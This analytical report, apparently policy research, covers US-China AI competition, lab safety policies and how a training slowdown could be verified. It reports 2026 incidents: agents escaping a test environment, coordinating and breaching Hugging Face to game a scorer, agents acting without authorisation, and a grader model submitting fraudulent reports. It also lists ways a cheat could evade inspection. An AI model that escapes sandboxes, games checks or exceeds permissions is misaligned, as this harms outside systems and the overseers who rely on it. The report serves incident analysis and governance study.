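In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, or the two split it if they tied. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of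 the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table compares how often people took risks with what two players could expect to earn if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Earnings if both always play safe | Earnings if both always play unsafe | Average share of unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|
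| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | 56% |

Even at the highest risk, when two careful players would have earned about eight times as much as two reckless ones, people chose the unsafe option more than half the time. One reason is that a single unsafe move beats a player who always plays safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, one unsafe move carries only a 10% risk of a setback and lets the player win the whole prize instead of half.

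Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). People's general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, took more risks than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

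In one analysis, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. But the analysis the researchers had planned beforehand allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, among players who had just played safe, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, and the difference could have been chance.

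The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely significant by the usual statistical standard, and it was not significant when the analysis left out what players had done in the first round. After making an unsafe choice themselves, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another.

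AI models have since played the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that their strategies were more extreme than people's.

All this is weak evidence about governments. The players were strangers who could not talk to each other, had two minutes for each decision and stood to win a few pounds. Governments have advisers, allies and years to negotiate, and far more to lose, which could make them either more careful or more afraid. The game also put only the winner at risk, whereas if a country lost control of a superintelligence, its rival would suffer too. That shared danger is the main reason to think the two might cooperate.

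## What competition has done to safety in practice

AI companies have loosened safety rules because of competition, and some have said so in writing. It is harder to show that competition has caused an accident, and there is almost no direct evidence that the rivalry with China has caused one.

When an American company's AI does something dangerous, there are at least three possible causes. The company may have been rushing to beat other American companies, or rushing to beat China. Or its models may have become capable enough for an old fault to do serious damage, which could happen however fast the company was moving. If American companies rush mostly because of one another, a law that bound them all would relieve much of the pressure without China's agreement. If the cause is rising capability, slowing down only postpones the accident unless somebody uses the time to prevent it.

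### Safety rules that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous models. It wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

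The reasoning behind the clause is fairly good when the risk is misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will stop few of them. The same reasoning doesn't work for loss of control, because a second system that nobody can correct adds its own danger, however badly the first developer behaved.

Other companies have similar clauses. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them. Meta's framework, published the same month, counted a model as critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model could fall outside that category if a rival's model was equally dangerous.

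Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its old Responsible Scaling Policy required certain safeguards at each level of capability and committed the company to pausing if it lacked them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version dropped the pledge to pause, though Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions. One executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

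The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, thinks this explanation leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong" (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He adds that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". TIME reported in February that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. When two companies are nearly level, the leaders of each can convince themselves that the other is ahead, so neither company has to delay.

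These clauses are the best evidence that competition affects safety, because the companies wrote them and had no reason to make themselves look less careful. But they don't show which competitors matter. OpenAI's "another frontier AI developer" could as easily mean Google as DeepSeek, whose R1 model had come out three months earlier.

### Months or days of testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with newer models, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Its sources said the company was under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. The Decoder also mentioned the shorter reviews in an article about OpenAI's revised framework, under which the company would rely partly on automated tests.

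Shorter testing is not always worse, because automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Developers don't routinely publish how long they tested each model, so outsiders cannot tell whether testing periods have continued to shrink.

### The Hugging Face incident

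In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack software. Agents that were supposed to work separately got out of their test environment, used a shared message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board in a week and 700 joined the attack. The agents' most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

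They gained nothing by it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to satisfy a check that its scorer didn't make. OpenAI found several causes:

- Earlier training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating.
- The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group.
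- OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers to these internal tests.
- One team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related failure on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

OpenAI does not list haste or competitors among the causes. The outside investigators could not determine whether either contributed, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its response.

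The New York Times linked the incident to haste. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a partial reprint of the Times's 29 September report, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the incident. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

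This is strong evidence, because the warning described a weakness that OpenAI later listed among the causes. But a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. A launch date therefore cannot fully explain why nobody was watching the research model, although a habit of rushing tests might.

A company in a hurry can also neglect precautions that would hardly slow it down. OpenAI already had the safeguards that were missing from these tests. It estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been covering these tests. Extending the system to them would have taken compute and engineers' time, but probably not enough to let Google or Anthropic get ahead.

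*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo blamed weak security and sloppy training, and said other AI companies were not much better. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously but needs to improve faster.

### The other incidents of 2026

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI acting without authorisation. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that the company found or disclosed them months later. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases the model's written reasoning had included doubts about whether this was allowed. In October a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit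 fraudulent reports.

Forlini does not link these cases to haste. She quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks the scoring programs in OpenAI's training rewarded cheating whenever they failed to detect it. A company in a hurry is more likely to leave such a fault in place, but one that took its time could make the same mistake.

In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The reported facts do not tie the breach to a launch date or a competitor.

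OpenAI's competitors Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed incidents in which their AI got out of test environments and attacked other systems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI post. Anthropic had published more at that point, so the difference doesn't mean that its models misbehave seven times as often. All these companies are competing, so there is no unhurried developer to compare them with.

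Rising capability explains part of the pattern. In its report on Hugging Face, OpenAI recalls an AI from about a decade ago that scored points in a boat-racing game by repeatedly hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The system in 2026 had much the same fault, since it also collected a reward without doing the job, but the earlier one was only playing a game and harmed nobody. Researchers still have not fixed this fault, and competition makes the problem worse by bringing more capable systems sooner.

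### Security against foreign rivals

Competition between American companies may also help China. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's security. They said employees had warned top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some employees came to think management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

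Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders put speed ahead of security, even when the threat comes from America's worst enemies, AsiaOne reports. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work separate, with strict access controls. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of the sources.

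These are the views of former employees and unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence than the emails. If they are right, racing other American companies can make it easier for China to catch up. Anyone who wants speed in order to stay ahead of China should then support security rules that delay all American developers equally.

The rivalry with China affects safety mainly through government. Trump and his officials cite it when they reject rules that would make all American companies slow down together. Hegseth cited the risks of moving too slowly when he told the Pentagon to accept imperfect alignment. Basu notes that the White House Accord made self-regulation the government's response to the year's safety failures. This leaves companies to restrain themselves while competing with one another.

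### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

The evidence of misuse is better for cyberattacks than for biology. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese government had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. AI did 80–90% of the work. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, and Claude's reports sometimes listed passwords that did not work.

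The case is awkward for both sides of the debate. Anthropic is among the more cautious developers, but its caution did not prevent the attack. The attackers also didn't need a Chinese model, so the West's lead did not keep a powerful tool from people working for the Chinese government.

Models have since become much better at hacking. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and worked on safeguards, then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

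In biology, the best experiment found no significant benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%). With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Across all the individual tasks combined, the best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or made success less likely.

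The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 25 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than OpenAI's o3, which was one of the best models then. That gain would have taken nearly two years at the earlier rate of progress. Newer models may give better advice and notice more of a beginner's mistakes, though the beginner still has to do the laboratory work by hand. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower risk threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons of these kinds. These judgements rest mostly on tests of the models, and another trial with novices would be more convincing.

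### When competition makes AI safer

Customers want AI that does what they ask and doesn't break into other people's computers. A company that sells reliable agents can take business from one whose agents are unreliable, so even a purely commercial developer has a reason to do some kinds of safety work.

The Hugging Face incident offers some support for this. OpenAI later tested how often its model would try to compromise computer systems during the same hacking tasks. The setup and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could cut that rate by more than 99%. So OpenAI had built good protection into the product it sold, but the accident happened in internal tests that no customer would see. Competition is likely to do least for safety in internal work like this, where companies train and test their most capable models.

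Companies also publish their failures, which they probably wouldn't do if competition rewarded only speed. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and the two organizations accepted no payment for their investigation. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems in September. But OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. Companies may be less open about accidents that nobody outside has noticed.

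OpenAI has also slowed down while its competitors kept going. Besides the two-week pause, it kept its largest planned training run on hold and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". So a company can show restraint despite competition, but OpenAI did so after a very public failure, and some of its restraint was brief. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

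OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on 6 September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. The same day, the company reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own.

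Powerful models can help defenders too. In early July, after its agents crashed a program its researchers relied on, OpenAI told the program's maker about one of the flaws the agents had exploited. This gave the maker a chance to protect its other customers. Anthropic lets cybersecurity organisations apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions than the version it sells to everyone. Both examples depend on a careful developer finding the flaws before a criminal does.

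### Does racing cause accidents?

The record supports the weaker claim that competition leads companies to loosen their promises and neglect precautions. Haste also probably contributed to the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI's executives answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule, and poor monitoring then contributed to the accident. But one case is too few to show how much riskier racing makes AI in general. There is much less reason to blame the rivalry with China directly.

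Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Investigators of the space shuttle accidents could question managers about their decisions, whereas METR and Redwood mainly had transcripts of what the agents did. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also recommends which records developers should keep for investigators. The most useful records for judging whether companies rushed would be the planned release date, any warnings from staff, and what managers did about them.

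Researchers would also need to know how much work the agents were doing. If incidents doubled while agents did five times as much work, the rate per task would have fallen by 60%. Researchers would have to allow for better monitoring as well, because a company that looks harder will find more incidents.

The slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic could provide a rough experiment if both companies published their incident rates from before and after. But OpenAI also tightened its safeguards when it slowed down, so a fall in its incidents would not show which change had helped. A more informative comparison would be between teams at one company that work under the same safeguards, some with release deadlines and some without.

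## Whether a slowdown could be agreed and verified

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but neither has offered to limit how fast its developers build AI. A slowdown would need a limit that both could accept and a way to detect violations. Verifying a limit looks more feasible than agreeing on one, at least for large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of power.

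### What the two governments have done

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They arranged no way to verify this, and it is hard to think of one, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot observe whether a human would control the decision to launch them.

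The Trump administration discussed AI with China in September 2026 as a small part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng handled it alongside tariffs. The US proposed that each government notify the other of significant AI incidents, *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports.

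Xi accepted the idea during his state visit to Washington later that month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) both list a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents among the visit's results. The Chinese ministry put these seventh out of eight. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

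Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject of AI "exactly where it is". About a week after Xi left, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down wider cooperation. A government can want to hear about a rival's accidents without wanting to limit its own companies.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The word "major" is vague, so the pledge might not cover a drone that picks its own target in a skirmish. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Xi also called more broadly on both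 countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь*, 2026).

Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

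Scientists have gone further than their governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed "red lines" for AI. They wrote, for example, that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Similar meetings during the Cold War helped lead to nuclear treaties, though the process took years.

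The United Nations has mostly set up forums for discussing AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI, which China co-sponsored, and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI, which the United States co-sponsored. A year later the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can inspect a data centre, and the Trump administration has said it rejects any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

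### What an agreement could limit

| What governments could limit | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Better methods get more out of the same compute |
| Chip stocks | A ceiling on each country's AI chips | It also restricts harmless uses |
| Use of AI to build AI | A wait before a new model may help with research | The work happens inside companies and looks like ordinary programming |
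| Release of dangerous models | No open weights above a set level of ability | Companies can still use the models internally |

A limit on how many AI chips each country can hold would be one of the easier limits to check and probably the hardest to negotiate. Nvidia makes about 26 times as much computing power a year as Huawei. If both countries froze their holdings at current levels, China would have to accept permanently having fewer chips. If they set equal ceilings, America would have to give up most of its chips or let China catch up.

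In 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented their country's smaller share, and Japan left the system at the end of 1936.

A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on any single training run would restrain developers in both America and China, because Huawei's site at Horinger could carry out that many in about five weeks. America would still have more chips for experiments and for serving customers.

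Keeping dangerous models out of the hands of terrorists may be the easiest aim for the West and China to share. But Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, so China would bear most of the burden of a ban on releasing them.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, who want America and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence. Its main rules are these:

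- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or spend more than 10<sup>23</sup> on further training of an existing one. Developers must declare runs above 10<sup>22</sup> and let inspectors monitor them.
- Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must move it to a declared site, where inspectors can check what it is doing. Inspectors also monitor chip production.
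- Governments ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce, such as work on training with much less compute.
- Members may demand inspections of suspicious sites, and they protect whistleblowers.

The ceiling on training is 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or 20 times as many, to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. People could keep using the models they already had.

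The chip rule fits the ceiling reasonably well. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a university could keep a small cluster without posing much of a threat. But the same cluster could put 10<sup>23</sup> operations into improving a stolen model in about six months.

If a country broke the rules, other members could take "protective actions", from sabotaging its AI projects through cyberattacks to seizing chips and destroying data centres by force. The threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable against China or the United States because both have nuclear weapons. If either openly broke the treaty, the other would more likely start racing again than bomb its rival's data centres.

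Scher and colleagues think their system would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will doesn't exist. Governments could also use most of the same system to enforce a slowdown rather than a halt, by setting the ceiling at 10<sup>26</sup> operations instead of 10<sup>24</sup>.

### How inspectors could check

| Method | What it can detect | How a cheat could evade it | Does it work today? |
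|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips missing from the declared stock | Smuggle them, or hide them before the count starts | Feasible for new chips, but much harder for those already sold |
| Satellite images of buildings, power lines and heat | Large data centres | Build underground, or use many small sites | Yes, for large sites |
| Site inspections | Undeclared chips and cables | Move equipment first, or refuse entry | The methods exist, but no treaty allows them for AI |
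| Checks on what chips are doing | Training runs above the limit | Split up a run, or tamper with the records | Only in early forms |
| Resident evaluators | Broken rules inside a company | Put the secret project somewhere else | Just starting in America |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and banned research | Use a small, loyal team, or threaten people | Sometimes, and less often in dictatorships |

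Only a few factories can make the best AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory. Chips already sold are harder to count, and small errors matter. Nvidia is making the equivalent of about 23 million H100s this year. If inspectors lost track of 1% of that, the equivalent of 230,000 H100s would be missing, almost three times as much computing power as Huawei has at Horinger.

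Inspectors could help verify a chip's location by having a server send it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This makes smuggling harder, but it can't locate a chip that never connects to the server.

Epoch AI counts cooling equipment in satellite images, and infrared cameras can show whether a building is giving off heat. At a declared site, inspectors could also read the electricity meter. Large training runs often cause regular swings in power use, because thousands of chips calculate and then exchange data in step. An operator can disguise this pattern with batteries or dummy calculations, so meter readings are better evidence that chips are busy than of what they are doing.

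Inspectors need records to find out what chips are doing. In the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to create them. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a log of its training, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check whether the fingerprints matched.

They would not have to check every chip. If a cheat uses a fraction *f* of the declared chips for a banned run and inspectors check *n* chips at random, their chance of picking at least one of the guilty chips is

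1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of chips are being used to break an agreement, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many chips there are. This is encouraging for declared sites, but it doesn't help with secret ones, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

The records are also harder to interpret than they were in 2023, because training with reinforcement learning makes a model produce huge numbers of answers, which looks much like serving customers.

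The same formula gives a rough estimate of how likely whistleblowers are to expose a secret project. If 300 people work on the project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 95%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of a report falls to 14%.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, three based on hardware and three on people. They concluded that governments could eventually rely on a combination of these methods, but that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

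### How long a cheat would need

Suppose a government hides some chips and secretly trains a model. The time it needs is

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *s* × *u*)

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of hidden chips, *s* their speed and *u* the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The table uses the H100's 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for *s* and 40% for *u*, and the power column assumes chips as efficient as Huawei's at Horinger.

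| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Power needed | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 21 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 208 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Training a frontier model today takes roughly 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anyone breaking the agreement with 100,000 chips could train one in a month, but the site would be larger than Horinger, which analysts found and measured from satellite images. A site with 10,000 chips would use about as much power as a factory and could pass for one. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations there would take most of a year, which would give spies, inspectors and frightened employees some time to expose it.

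Experiments would probably slow down a government that was cheating. If the experiments before the final run took nine times as much compute as the run itself, the times in the table would all be ten times as long. But the government could do many of its experiments openly, as small permitted runs, or skip them by stealing a finished model and improving it.

Better algorithms are the larger problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years the cheat with 10,000 chips would need about a month instead of nine and a half. Inspectors would have to lower the ceiling and look for ever smaller sites. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research on efficient training, but that ban is the hardest part of their treaty to enforce, because the research may need only a few people with a good idea and a modest number of chips. A slowdown based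 on compute alone would therefore work best for the first few years and become steadily less effective after that.

### Secrets and private companies

An inspector who can tell what a chip is doing might also learn how a company trains its models. Neither government would want its rival to have that information, and American companies have become very protective of their methods, even with outside evaluators in the US.

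Inspectors could rerun samples of a developer's training on sealed machines that engineers from both countries had examined, and learn only whether the developer had kept to the limit. Nuclear inspectors have solved similar problems. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. They measured the containers leaving the factory and could X-ray part of a missile to check that it was not a banned type, without seeing the whole design. Keeping part of a design hidden is harder with software, because someone who leaves with a good idea for training can use it immediately.

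Private companies own most of the world's AI chips, whereas missile factories worked for governments. The White House Accord asks American companies for independent audits, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But the Accord is voluntary, so China could not rely on it. America would need a law giving inspectors the right to enter companies' sites.

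The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model for verifying a slowdown. Its inspectors have visited private chemical plants thousands of times, and companies can protect trade secrets unrelated to the inspection. If Congress passed a law like the one Amodei wants, it would put evaluators inside American AI companies even without an international agreement, and some of their findings could go to an international body. Beijing can give orders to its companies more easily than Washington can, but it could also order them to help it cheat.

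### Missiles and germs

Limits on strategic missiles mostly held. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, America and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 nuclear warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. They exchanged data, and each allowed up to 18 inspections a year. They carried out more than 300 inspections before Russia suspended its participation. Missiles need silos, submarines or large vehicles, so satellites could do much of the monitoring.

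Satellites could also catch large violations of other treaties. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences forbade it. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed much more badly. It has banned the weapons altogether since 1975, but it has no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme until the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn the programme's true scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

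That case makes whistleblowers look unreliable, since so many people kept the secret for so long. Countries later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

AI currently resembles both kinds of weapon. A data centre that can train a frontier model quickly is large, expensive and dependent on a few suppliers, much like a missile force. Algorithms and trained models are more like germs, in that they are small, easy to copy, useful for peaceful work and developed in ordinary laboratories. An agreement on large training runs could therefore hold for some years, as missile limits did, while one that depended on stopping research could prove as hard to enforce as the Biological Weapons Convention. As training gets cheaper, AI will become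 more like biology, so an agreement would be easier to check if it started soon.

An AI slowdown may need stricter verification than missile treaties did. Each side had so many warheads that a few dozen hidden ones would not have changed the balance, so inspectors could tolerate small errors. But if the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, one hidden project could be enough to gain it. People who expect that need nearly perfect checks, while those who mainly want another year or two of safety work can accept weaker ones, because an agreement that catches most cheating would still slow most development.

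### What they could do without much trust

The incident channel is the easiest place to begin, because each side wants to know when the other's AI escapes control. Australia had to wait months to hear about the Medicare breach. If an American agent got into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an attack, and an early call from Washington could prevent a dangerous response. Amodei has welcomed the channel.

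The US-China channel for AI incident alerts has little substance yet. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments have not announced who will staff it, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for deciding when to call. A government might also lie, so the other side would need some evidence, such as logs from the AI agent involved, and a technical contact who could explain them.

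Governments can agree on reporting rules quickly when they are frightened. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, they adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents whose radiation might cross a border. A similar rule for AI could start with agents that enter foreign computer systems without permission, because these are easier to define than "dangerous" models.

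Cooperating on safety research requires even less trust, because each country gains if the other's AI stays under control. Bessent already wants to exchange testing methods, and Kyle Chan of Brookings has said cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons would be a poor first choice, since a terrorist could use a good test as a list of what to learn. Methods for detecting when a model is cheating or hiding its goals would be safer to share.

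These measures would not slow development, but the two governments could also start building the tools to verify a slowdown before they agreed to one. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether their instruments could verify a limit on underground tests. The two countries had signed a treaty setting that limit in 1974 but had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted they could check compliance. It came into force in 1990. For AI, each country could set aside a small data centre with older chips, have its own engineers try to hide a training run there, and invite the other country's engineers to find it.
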